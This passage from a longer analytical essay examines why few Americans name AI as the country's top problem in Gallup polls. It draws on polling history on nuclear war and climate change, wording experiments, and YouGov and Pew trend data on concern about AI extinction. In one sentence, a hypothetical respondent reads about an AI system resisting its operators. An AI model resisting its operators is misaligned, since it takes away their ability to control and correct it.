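War became a much more common answer as unemployment became less common, probably in part because people had fewer economic problems to name. Another series of surveys, which began in 1982, found a similar shift. In the Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy*, the share naming nuclear war as their chief concern rose from 17% to 26%, while the share naming unemployment fell from 46% to 24%.

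The peace movement is a less convincing explanation because its peak came too early. The Nuclear Freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It brought over a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982 but was past its height by 1983, according to Powell's master's thesis on nuclear anxiety in the 1980s. Four months after the Central Park demonstration, only 3% of Americans named war as a top problem in a Gallup poll.

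Mentions of war then fell from 23% to 5% between April 1987 and September 1988. Unemployment was also becoming a less common answer, but less competition from other problems can't explain a fall in mentions of war. By then, relations with the Soviet Union had improved, and the two countries had signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The share of people who put the chance of a world war at 50% or higher fell more slowly, from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. Only 2% named war to Gallup in May 1989, so many people still thought war was likely without naming it as a top problem.

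Gallup's category for war was broad, so these figures overstate how many people had nuclear war in mind. In January 1986, 30% named international tensions, including 11% who named nuclear war and the arms race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). Terrorism and the Middle East made up much of the rest. If nuclear war made up a similar share of the category a year earlier, about 10% of Americans named it then.

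That is still about ten times the highest share that Gallup's technology category reached between October 2025 and September 2026. Evidently, people will name a global catastrophe that hasn't happened yet if it feels close enough, even when the question includes the words "this country" and "today".

### Worried, but thinking about something else

The gap remained wide even when fear of nuclear war was most intense. In June 1983, 51% of Americans said the possibility of nuclear war worried them "a lot", according to polls for Time that Powell collected. The figure rose to 59% in September, after a Soviet jet shot down a Korean airliner, and was 60% in December. In a survey from the same date in December, 18% considered nuclear war the country's top concern and 52% named an economic one. So at most about three in ten of those who worried a lot about nuclear war considered it the top concern.

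In a 1981 Newsweek poll, 47% said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds, and only 18% said they often thought and worried about it. People who avoid thinking about nuclear war are unlikely to mention it to a Gallup pollster. They would look the same as people who don't care, although they may be too frightened to dwell on the subject.

In November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film that showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and the suffering of the survivors. The film gave researchers an unusual chance to study how heavy publicity affects public concern, and Fiske (1986) reviewed dozens of studies of its effects in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. People thought about nuclear war more often after the broadcast, but this wore off within several weeks. The increase also occurred among people who hadn't watched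 the film, which suggests that the surrounding news coverage mattered more than the film itself.

The studies found no measurable change in people's views on arms control or defence spending, or in how likely they thought nuclear war was. Gallup's figures also show no lasting effect, since 14% named war the month before the broadcast and 11% three months after.

Fiske also drew on more than 50 studies to describe the typical American's attitude to nuclear war. This person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely, expected to die if it happened, and seldom worried about it. They supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, as 77% of Americans did, but took no action to bring one about. Attitudes to AI are much the same, in that most adults agreed with the CAIS statement in 2023 and most also said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

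Activists against nuclear weapons held only somewhat stronger views than everyone else. They differed mainly in how often they thought about nuclear war and in their belief that ordinary citizens could help prevent it. This is better evidence for the role of hopelessness than the AI polls provide, though joining a movement may also make people more hopeful.

Fear of nuclear war may have affected people's private decisions even when they didn't mention it to pollsters. Using telephone surveys from April and October 1990, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to save money. The surveys can't prove that fear was the cause, but if it was, it affected whether people saved in a year when about 1% of Americans named war as the country's top problem.

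### Changing the question without suggesting an answer

Survey researchers studied the most important problem question itself during these years. *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) is among the studies Yeager and colleagues cite as showing that changing the question's format can change how people answer it. Schuman's 1987 experiment with Jacqueline Scott showed that people strongly tend to choose problems from a list when they are given one.

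When a survey lists problems, it is hard to tell whether people had thought of them before hearing the list. Yeager and colleagues avoided this by keeping the question open-ended and changing only the place and time it referred to. They ran three experiments in autumn 2009, while the United States was recovering from a severe recession.

The first used an online panel of 906 adults. Interviewers had recruited them by visiting randomly chosen homes, and had given them a laptop or its value in cash so that people without a computer could take part. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the question. One was the usual version about the country today, another asked about the world today, and a third asked about the world in the future. The fourth asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it".

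The table shows how often people gave certain answers first.

| First problem named | Country, today | World, today | World, future | World, future, if nothing is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy or unemployment | 49% | 32% | 21% | 10% |
| Global warming or the environment | 1% | 7% | 14% | 25% |
| Terrorism | 2% | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Overpopulation | 0% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
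| Disease or AIDS | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Global warming and the environment went from one of the rarest answers to the most common, although no version of the question mentioned them. Only 211 to 237 people were asked each version, but the 24-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The second experiment repeated the comparison by telephone with 1,005 adults. Half heard the usual question first, and 2% named global warming or the environment. The other half first heard the version about the world's future if nothing is done, and 21% gave one of those answers.

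The third experiment tested 12 versions of the question on 3,486 members of an online panel to separate the effects of individual words. Only 2.1% of those invited took part, so the sample is a poor guide to how common each answer was among Americans. The comparison between versions is more reliable because the researchers assigned participants to versions at random.

Under the usual wording, 1% named global warming or the environment. Asking about the country's future instead of its present raised this to 4%, and asking about the world today raised it to 6%. Asking about the future of the world raised it to 19%, a much larger increase than the other two combined. Adding the phrase "if nothing is done to stop it" brought it to 21%, and replacing "important" with "serious" made no clear difference.

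The words "this country", then, were at least as big an obstacle to people naming climate change as the word "today". A danger that threatens every country equally may be harder to think of as a national problem. Americans readily named the war with Iran in 2026, but their own forces were fighting in it.

### What a different question measures

Jon Krosnick, one of the researchers, concluded from these results that traditional surveys had "systematically underestimated" the priority Americans gave to global warming and the environment, according to *Opinion polls underestimate Americans' concern about the environment, study finds* (2010). The paper itself is more cautious. Yeager and colleagues wrote that their findings don't suggest the traditional question is flawed, and they recommended asking both versions.

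The paper's conclusion is easier to defend because the two questions are about different things. A farmer might consider global warming the most serious problem the world will face but want the government to deal with unemployment first. His answer about the future doesn't show whether he gives climate change priority, because that depends on what he wants done now.

The researchers tried to cover this by also asking how much effort the federal government should put into serious future problems. In the telephone survey, 76% wanted a lot or a great deal. This is prompted agreement, and respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for that effort, but it helps to interpret their other answers. Of those who wanted this much effort, 24% put global warming or the environment first, compared with 11% of the rest. So about 18% of adults (24% of 76%) both put it first and wanted a lot or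 a great deal of effort on future problems.

### How much rewording might help AI

Because people were randomly assigned to the questions, the wording must have caused the rise in mentions of climate change. The question named no problem, so it can't have created the belief that climate change is serious. Many people evidently held that belief already but didn't consider climate change a proper answer to a question about the country today.

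Extinction from AI is also a global danger that most people place in the future. If some of those who fear it leave it out of their answers to Gallup for the same reason, they should name it when asked about the world's future. Part of AI's near-absence from Gallup's results would then come from the question rather than from a lack of concern. The experiments make this likely, but they don't show how large that part is.

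Yeager and colleagues measured how each change to the question affected the *odds* that someone would name global warming or the environment, meaning the number of people who named it divided by the number who didn't. Asking about the world multiplied the odds by about 4.4, asking about the future by 3.2, and adding "if nothing is done to stop it" by 1.4. A rough calculation suggests that all three changes together could multiply the odds by about 20.

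Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 Americans would name AI in answer to Gallup's usual question, which is odds of 4 to 996. If the new wording had the same effect on AI as on climate change, the odds would rise to about 80 to 996, meaning about 7% of people would name AI. That would be a large increase, but AI would still be far behind climate change at 25%.

The true effect could easily be smaller. Nuclear weapons also endanger the whole world, yet the new questions raised the share of people naming them only from 0% to 2% or 3%. The share naming disease barely changed, although the experiments took place during the swine flu pandemic. Rewording the question apparently raises the share only if people already have the danger in mind. These examples are consistent with any share from about 1% to 7% for AI.

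By 2009, scientists and campaigners had been publicly warning about climate change for decades, and Al Gore and the United Nations' climate panel had shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize for their work on it. So many Americans could readily name climate change when pollsters asked about a danger to the future of the world. Most Americans have had only a few years to connect AI with human extinction.

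Nuclear weapons were the subject of huge protests and a famous television film in the 1980s, but few people thought of them in 2009, even when asked about the future of the world. Recent coverage may matter more than how long a danger has been in the news. If so, people could be more likely to think of AI, which now gets far more attention than nuclear weapons did in 2009.

The most direct way to settle this would be to repeat the telephone experiment today and count how many people name AI under each wording. Gallup has also used a wording that falls between the two, asking Americans what the nation's most important problem will be in 25 years. More people named the environment in response to that question than when asked about today. That wording would keep the focus on the United States but let people name AI even if they don't think it is doing harm yet.

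### Climate change stays near the bottom

Rewording a poll question can reveal concern about climate change, but it doesn't tell us whether that concern ever became a priority. In polls by CBS News and the New York Times from 2007 to September 2009, the share naming the environment or global warming as a top problem never rose above 3%, according to Yeager and colleagues. Political Psychology Research Group's *Priority* reports that Gallup found 1% in 2010. In July 2026, Gallup's figure for the environment was again 1%.

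These readings leave out most of the years between 2010 and 2026, so they can't rule out a temporary rise. They do show that 16 years of further warnings, protests and international negotiations didn't produce a lasting increase.

The recession only partly explains the low figures around 2009. Mentions of the economy and unemployment rose from 24% in January 2008 to 61% a year later, which left less room for other answers. But few people named climate change in 2007 either, before the worst of the crisis. The environment was a more common answer in April 1990, two weeks before the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day, when 8% named it to Gallup and only 3% named unemployment. By March 1991, only 2% named the environment.

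When pollsters asked about climate change directly, they got much higher numbers. In spring 2011, 71% of Americans said it should be at least a medium priority for the president and Congress, according to Yale/George Mason University's *Public support for climate and energy policies* (2011). That total combines the 31% who chose "medium", the 27% who chose "high" and the only 13% who chose "very high". People in the "very high" group are the most likely to name climate change unprompted.

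Big Think published a more sceptical reading of such polls while Barack Obama was trying to pass climate legislation. It argued that public support for action looks soft, even among Democrats and independents, once people have to compare global warming with other problems. On this view, the traditional question is useful to politicians because Congress also has to choose between problems. The experiments on wording don't refute this argument, because they show that people care about climate change without measuring how much they would give up for it.

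Opinions about climate change also seem to have been unsettled, even after years of attention to the issue. Yale/George Mason University's *Six Americas* (2011) found that more than a third of Americans agreed they could easily change their minds about global warming. Concern was highest in autumn 2008 and hadn't returned to that level by May 2011.

Political division may also have limited how many people would name climate change. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, from Washington University in St. Louis, draws on answers from 10,492 people asked since 2023 to name the country's single most important problem. Democrats and Republicans both put the economy and inflation first, but they differed over climate change. When one party largely dismisses a problem, there are fewer people who might put it first. AI doesn't yet divide the parties in the same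 way, though Democratic supporters were already more likely to call it important in 2026.

### When events bring opinions to life

In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), the political scientist V. O. Key described *latent opinion*, views that have little effect on politics until something activates them. Politicians may have to consider such views long before they appear in polls, because voters could punish them later. If concern about extinction from AI is latent in this sense, its near-absence from Gallup's results may be a poor guide to how people would react to a disaster.

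Lakshya Jain made a similar point in The Argument's discussion of its poll, where he compared AI with the end of Roe v. Wade. He recalled that opinion "just collapsed" once the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

Shifts in Gallup's polling suggest that an event can quickly turn a neglected danger into a national priority. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, 37% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the most important problem, and another 13% named war or feelings of fear.

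Disease is an even closer comparison with AI, because people had so rarely named it. In the first two of the 2009 wording experiments, 1% at most named it, even when they thought about the world's future. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 32% named the virus in the COVID States Project's *Most important problem facing the country today*.

The same evidence shows how quickly a priority can fade. The table compares high points with later readings.

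| Problem | High point | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 31%, November 1962 | 3%, September 1963 |
| War and international tensions | 27%, January 1985 | 2%, May 1989 |
| Drugs | 38%, November 1989 | 6%, January 1995 |
| Crime and violence | 52%, August 1994 | 23%, January 1997 |
| Terrorism | 37%, November 2001 | 2%, September 2009 |

The figures for Cuba come from Smith's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*. The crisis brought the world close to nuclear war, but within a year hardly anyone considered Cuba the country's main problem. The last row compares different pollsters, since the 2009 figure comes from the first wording experiment, but the drop is too large for this difference to matter much.

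An issue can also become a priority without a single shocking event. The share of people naming drugs as a top problem rose from 2% in January 1985 to 38% almost five years later, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics. Concern about AI could build gradually through job losses, scams or arguments about data centres, but extinction might then remain a minor part of that concern.

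Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that people can accept a danger for decades without giving it priority. Public interest has faded while the missiles remained. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* traced one such decline between 1963 and 1980, and the fear of the mid-1980s also proved temporary. In 2016, FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* advised campaigners on how to make nuclear risk salient again. It described the threat as significant and growing, but nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among the public's concerns.

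The comparison with Roe v. Wade also has weaknesses. Americans had argued about abortion for half a century, and both sides had large organisations ready to mobilise voters. The Court's decision took effect at a clear moment, and voters who disliked it knew which party to blame. Opinions about AI are newer, and in July 2026 about half of Americans agreed with neither party on it. An AI disaster might make people angry without giving them an obvious way to vote. Jain himself said it was too soon to know the political consequences.

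Attention may also strengthen people's existing opinions without changing which side they take. Fiske describes this as a general effect of drawing attention to an issue, and it fits the studies of *The Day After*. After an accident, a woman who wants strict rules for AI might start writing to her senator, while her brother, who thinks AI will cure cancer, might worry more about overregulation. Polls taken before the accident would be a reasonable guide to which side was larger, but a poor guide to how many people on each side would act.

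So far, AI incidents, including those of summer 2026, have had little visible effect on the answers to Gallup's question. People may need to see a danger affect their own lives, as COVID-19 did, before they name it as a top problem. The nuclear fears of the 1980s suggest that a serious enough threat can be sufficient without a catastrophe, but Americans then faced a hostile superpower with thousands of warheads, which made the threat hard to forget.

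Waiting for an event to change public opinion is risky when the threat is extinction, because nobody would be left to respond. Opinion could change in time only if a smaller disaster came first and people took it as a warning. In The Argument's discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI more salient to the public and worried that it would take a crisis.

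## What the gap implies for the 2025 rise in concern

In summer 2025, 43% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race, up from 37% in March (YouGov, 2025). This rise alone doesn't show that fear of extinction was spreading or that AI was becoming a leading public issue. It followed an earlier fall, and people's general mood about AI was also getting worse at the time. By the autumn, hardly anyone was naming AI to Gallup as a top problem.

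### A return to the level of 2023

Pollsters have rarely asked the same question about AI for more than a year or two. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data is scarce and counts two YouGov series among the few exceptions. A third YouGov series, which asks how concerned people are that AI will end the human race, also goes back far enough to be useful.

| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
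|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The first and third rows come from two YouGov pages (both 2023). The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and the latest figure is from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

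Concern in June 2025 was the same as in November 2023, and by spring 2026 it was one point below where it started. If YouGov had skipped the two surveys in the middle, the series would look flat. The 2025 rise is therefore better described as a recovery.

The share who are *very* concerned has changed even less. It was 19% and 18% in the two polls of April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026. The June 2025 poll, which prompted reports of rising concern, had the lowest share of the five.

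The share of people who said they weren't sure how concerned they were rose from 13% in the first poll in 2023 to 18% in April 2026. The share who were not very or not at all concerned rose from 40% in the first poll to 47% in November 2023, and was 38% in April 2026.

YouGov also changed its party weighting as the country's politics shifted, from 33% Democratic and 28% Republican in the second poll of April 2023 to 31% Democratic and 32% Republican in June 2025. This can't explain much of the fall in concern between those polls. Even if Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to be concerned, the new targets would lower the total by less than half a point.

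That nine-point difference comes from a YouGov survey of February and March 2026, which is easy to mistake for part of the series. It found that 41% were concerned about *a technology* ending the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so, although AI is only one of the technologies that might. This four-point difference could be due to chance, but in 2023 people were likewise more concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons than about extinction in general. Adding the 41% to the table would create a dip in early 2026 that may come entirely from the wording.

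### Testing the six points

Two polls can differ by several points even if nobody has changed their mind, because each interviews a different set of people. The *standard error* of the difference measures how large such accidental gaps typically are. For 37% of 1,132 people and 43% of 1,112 people, it is

√(0.37 × 0.63 / 1,132 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,112) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

Six points is 2.9 times as large. But this ratio assumes simple random samples, and weighting makes YouGov's results less precise, just as it does Gallup's. Statisticians call the loss of precision the *design effect*, and estimate it by adding one to the square of the standard deviation of the weights. In April 2026 that standard deviation was 0.809, which gives a design effect of about 1.65. The 1,099 interviews were therefore as informative as about 660 unweighted ones.

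With the same design effect, the standard error for the 2025 comparison grows to about 2.7 points, and the rise is 2.3 standard errors. A gap that large would appear by chance about once in 40 comparisons. Rounding adds more doubt, because the published 37% and 43% could be 37.4% and 42.6%, or 36.6% and 43.4%. The unrounded difference between the samples could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 7 points, or 1.9 to 2.6 standard errors.

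YouGov asked dozens of questions about AI in these surveys and wrote about the answers that had changed. If each of 40 unrelated questions had a one-in-40 chance of moving this much by accident, at least one probably would.

The surveys before and after are more persuasive. The two low readings, from late 2024 and March 2025, average 36.5%, and the two later ones average 44%. The 7.5-point difference is about four standard errors, too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error. By the same method, the fall from 43% in November 2023 to 36% a year later is about three standard errors. Anyone who accepts the rise as real should also accept the fall, which attracted much less attention.

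All these calculations assume that sampling is the only source of accidental variation, but answers to another YouGov question suggest it isn't. YouGov regularly asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. The share who expected positive effects was 26% in June 2025. Six weeks later it was 32%, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It was 26% again in January, according to YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), and 31% in April.

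Differences between the surveys, such as which members of YouGov's online panel took part or which questions they had just answered, seem a likelier explanation than Americans becoming more hopeful, then less, then more again within ten months. The four readings of hopefulness vary nearly twice as much as expected from sampling error. If answers about extinction exceed sampling error to the same degree, the rise between March and June is only about 1.3 standard errors, which is unremarkable, and the difference between the two pairs of surveys is about 2.3. Four readings are too few to measure this extra variation well, but they are a good reason not to rely heavily on any single pair of polls.

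### A series that did not move

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The figures below come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
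| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

The large increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, and nothing comparable happened in 2025. Pew interviewed 5,023 adults in June 2025, two weeks before YouGov's survey, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. If its 2024 survey was about as precise, a rise of more than one or two points on this question is unlikely. Pew's results are also a better guide to the whole population, because Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, while YouGov's panel is made up of volunteers.

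Pew and YouGov could both be right. Pew asks about AI in daily life, and someone can grow more afraid of extinction without becoming more worried about daily life. Pew also asks for a comparison, and the half of the public who had already given the most worried answer could not report greater concern. Finally, Pew asks only once a year, so it would miss a dip in concern that began after its 2024 survey and ended by June 2025.

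Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows that the flat total also hides opposite changes among younger and older people.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern among adults under 30 rose by eight points in 2025 and another eight in 2026, while it fell among people aged 50 to 64. Young adults were the least concerned group in 2024, but by 2026 they were more concerned than every age group except the over-65s.

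This might be connected with the rise in YouGov's series, because young adults were also the most likely to be concerned about extinction in April 2023 (60% of those under 30, compared with 30% of those 65 and over). But people under 30 make up only about a fifth of the adult population, so an eight-point rise among them would add less than two points to the national figure. They could account for the whole six-point rise only if their concern about extinction rose by about 30 points.

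### Three ways to read the rise

Suppose Denise, a nurse, told YouGov in March that she was "not very concerned" about AI ending the human race, but in June said she was "somewhat concerned". She may have read about an AI system resisting its operators and decided that extinction was more likely than she had thought. If many people changed their answers for reasons like that, fear of catastrophe grew.

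She may instead have spent the spring correcting a transcription tool that adds made-up symptoms, and watching her son hand in essays he hadn't written. She thinks about extinction no more than before, but she likes AI less, so she answers every question about it slightly more negatively. In that case, her growing everyday worries also raised her reported concern about extinction. This could easily happen if people have one general attitude to AI, as the Clearer Thinking experiment suggested.

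The rise may also come from noise and question wording rather than from people changing their minds. YouGov interviewed different people in June, and they may have happened to be gloomier, or the earlier questions may have put them in a gloomier frame of mind.

The three explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different survey results. If fear of catastrophe grew, answers about extinction should have changed more than answers about everyday harms. If people became more negative about AI in general, both sets of answers should have changed by similar amounts. If the rise was noise, it should have faded in later surveys.

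### Most answers moved together

YouGov asked about many other effects of AI in the same months, which allows a rough check. The last column shows a prediction that assumes everyone's feelings about AI got worse by the same small amount between March and June, 0.15 standard deviations on a bell curve. That amount was chosen to roughly match the rise in concern about extinction, so only the other rows test the prediction.

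| Answer | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 | Predicted for June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | 40% | 47% | 46% | 46% |
| Little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information | 43% | 50% | 45% | 49% |
| Very concerned about dependence on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Very concerned about loss of creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
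| Very concerned about deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% | 64% |
| Very concerned about less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% | 47% |

The prediction is within about a point of the June figure in every row. Fear of extinction rose no faster than dislike of deepfakes or distrust of chatbots. The first row doesn't stand out, which suggests that nothing specific to catastrophe alarmed people that spring.

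YouGov chose which everyday concerns to write about, and presumably picked those that had risen, so the full set may have risen less. The seven rows also aren't independent evidence, because the same 1,112 people answered all the questions in June. If they happened to be gloomier than average, every row would rise even if the population's views hadn't changed.

The April 2026 results suggest that the June 2025 results were not an accident of sampling. A different sample gave nearly the same answers on every measure except trust, which recovered about five points. The share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on society had also been rising, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June, which looks more like a trend than a single odd survey.

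These surveys suggest that concern rose in 2025 because people became more negative about AI in general, not because they specifically feared extinction, but earlier surveys fit this explanation less well. Between 2023 and 2024, Pew's measure of general concern stayed at about 51% while concern about extinction fell in YouGov's surveys. If concern about extinction only reflected people's overall mood about AI, it shouldn't have fallen. It may have fallen because people were forgetting the warnings of spring 2023.

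Frequent users of AI don't fit the general explanation well either. YouGov found in April 2023 that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Yet in June 2025, people who used AI at least weekly were much more positive about its effect on society than the public as a whole, with 51% expecting a positive impact and 27% a negative one. Some people apparently like AI, use it often and still think it could cause extinction.

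Growing use could even have contributed to the rise in concern. If 10% of adults had gone from never using AI to using it often, and had adopted the views that frequent users held in 2023, total concern would have risen by 2.6 points. The real effect was probably smaller, because the frequent users of 2023 were early adopters and new users may not think like them.

### Fears about jobs rose at a different time

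The polls make it unlikely that worry about losing work caused the 2025 rise in concern, even though it is the most obvious everyday worry that could have affected people's answers to other questions about AI.

In its summary of the June survey, YouGov says that workers became less likely to expect AI to reduce jobs in their industry over the same period in which concern about extinction grew, but the periods differ. The share of workers expecting job losses fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, and the whole fall could have happened before March, so it isn't strong evidence against the idea.

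If each survey included about 500 workers, the 17-point drop in the share who expected fewer jobs in their industry was statistically significant, at more than four standard errors. Over the longer term, expectations of job losses and concern about extinction have repeatedly moved in opposite directions. The share of workers who expected fewer jobs rose nine points from June 2023 to 43% in YouGov's *How Americans feel about AI's role in their careers*, and reached 48% by August 2024. Concern about extinction was falling at around that time. Expectations of job losses then fell to 31% while concern about extinction rose.

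People's fears for their *own* jobs barely changed in YouGov's surveys. The share of workers concerned that AI might take their job or reduce their hours or pay was 35% in July 2023 and March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. In Quinnipiac University's telephone poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 21% of workers were concerned in April 2025 that AI might make their jobs obsolete, essentially the same as in May 2023.

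Worries about jobs did then increase, but mostly later.

| Question | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce jobs in my industry (YouGov, workers) | 31%, June | 41%, April |
| Concerned that AI will cost me my job, hours or pay (YouGov, workers) | 35%, June | 36%, April |
| Concerned that AI may make my job obsolete (Quinnipiac, workers) | 21%, April | 30%, March |
| Worried that technology could make my job obsolete (Gallup, workers) | 20% | 27% |
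| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities (Quinnipiac, adults) | 56%, April | 70%, March |

Gallup's figures, reported by Saad, cover the year up to September 2026, so the increase they show began after YouGov's June 2025 survey and can't explain its results. Quinnipiac's two polls were eleven months apart, starting in April 2025. Some of the increase between them could have happened before YouGov's survey, but two polls can't show when opinion changed.

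Concern about extinction barely moved while these fears were growing, going from 43% in June 2025 to 45% in April 2026. If fear for jobs made people more worried about extinction, the effect should have been most visible in this period. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because with samples this small the true change could have been anything from a fall of three points to a rise of seven.

YouGov's flat result for people's own jobs may not conflict with Quinnipiac's nine-point rise, because the samples here are also small. YouGov surveyed only about 500 workers in April 2026, and the true change since June 2025 could have been anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about nine. That range includes the increases that Quinnipiac and Gallup found. The questions also differ: a worker who expects AI to cut his hours would say yes to YouGov, but not necessarily to a pollster who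 asks whether his job will become obsolete.

### What the everyday worries were about

If worry about jobs didn't cause the rise in concern, other worries could have. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report that 57% of adults in June 2025 rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. They then asked people to explain their rating in their own words.

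The most common reason, given by 27% of those who rated the risks as high, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 18% mentioned the difficulty of knowing what is true, 17% doubted that people could control AI, and 11% worried about criminals and other malicious users.

Fear of extinction would fit most naturally in the control category, which includes about 10% of all adults (17% of 57%). But that category covers a wide range of worries. The man Kennedy and colleagues quote to illustrate it expected society to be too slow to regulate AI and unable to anticipate its effects, and he did not mention deaths. Loss of human skills was a more common reason for concern, at about 15% of all adults.

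These answers are consistent with YouGov's finding that concern about dependence and lost creativity had grown since March. They also show that people can call AI a high risk while thinking little about extinction. But Pew asked for reasons only after people had rated the risks, and only at one point in time, so the answers show what people worried about in June 2025 but not which worries had grown.

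A Reuters/Ipsos poll that August found a similar range of concerns. It surveyed 4,446 adults online, and over 70% feared that AI would replace jobs, according to *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025). *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* (Ticong) reports that 77% feared AI could stir up political chaos, about 66% feared people would replace relationships with AI companions, and 61% worried about the electricity AI uses. These answers were prompted, and one poll can't show a trend, but they do show that Americans had many reasons besides extinction to be uneasy about AI in mid-2025.

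Quinnipiac's polls suggest that opinion soured partly because people who had no view of AI came to expect harm. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share who expected more good fell by only four points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, from 18% to 11%. Views on education followed the same pattern, with "more harm" rising ten points to 64% and "more good" falling five.

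The simplest explanation for these totals is that undecided people became pessimists, though the totals don't prove it, because individuals may have moved in several directions. If that is what happened, much of the increase came from people forming a view for the first time rather than abandoning a hopeful one. People also had more information about AI and more experience with it to base a view on. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 47% in 2025. In Quinnipiac's, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between the two polls.

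Quinnipiac and YouGov both found Americans becoming more negative about AI's effects. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers and uses live interviewers, so its results don't share the weaknesses of YouGov's online panel. That makes the whole shift hard to dismiss as noise, though Quinnipiac's trend questions don't mention extinction.

### Which reading fits best

A general shift in opinion against AI explains the evidence from 2025 better than the alternatives. Concern about extinction and several everyday worries rose by similar amounts, the increases mostly lasted, and a second pollster using different methods also found people growing more negative. Jobs were probably not the main cause at first. The best evidence against a general shift is that Pew's series stayed flat, since such a shift should have affected it.

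The idea that fear of catastrophe grew on its own has less support, but no poll rules it out. People can become more pessimistic about AI in general and more afraid of extinction for separate reasons, and the totals would look much the same. YouGov could test this with the individual answers it already has, by comparing March with June among people who expected AI's effects on society to be positive. If concern about extinction rose by six points in that group too, a general dislike of AI couldn't explain the rise.

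The question about likely causes of extinction could also help, because YouGov labels it a tracking question, which means it is asked repeatedly over time. In August 2025, 16% chose AI. If that share was clearly lower before March, it would suggest that the danger itself had become more prominent in people's minds, because respondents had to choose AI over other causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. General dislike of AI should influence that choice less than it influences answers to a question about AI alone.

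Noise could plausibly explain the six-point rise between March and June, but it is much less likely to explain the difference between the winter of 2024–25 and the surveys since. Wording can't explain either change, because YouGov asked the same question throughout, though the questions before it in each survey may have differed.

### What Gallup's near-zero figures can settle

When Gallup asked about the country's most important problem, its technology category stayed at 1% or below from October 2025 to September 2026, despite the six-point rise in concern about extinction. Some would take this as evidence that the newly concerned weren't really concerned.

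The 2025 rise in concern could have almost no effect on how many people name AI as a top problem in Gallup's poll. If 1 in 100 of the newly concerned named it, total mentions would rise by 0.06 percentage points (1% of 6%), which is less than one extra person in a poll of 1,100.

| Share of the newly concerned who name AI | Rise in mentions | Extra people in a poll of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.06 points | 0.7 |
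| 1 in 20 | 0.3 points | 3 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.75 points | 8 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 points | 33 |

Two ordinary Gallup polls could reliably detect only the rises from about the third row of the table down. With a starting share of 0.4%, and allowing for weighting, two polls have to differ by about three-quarters of a percentage point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For a rise that large, about one in eight of the newly concerned would have to name AI, ahead of prices, immigration and the government.

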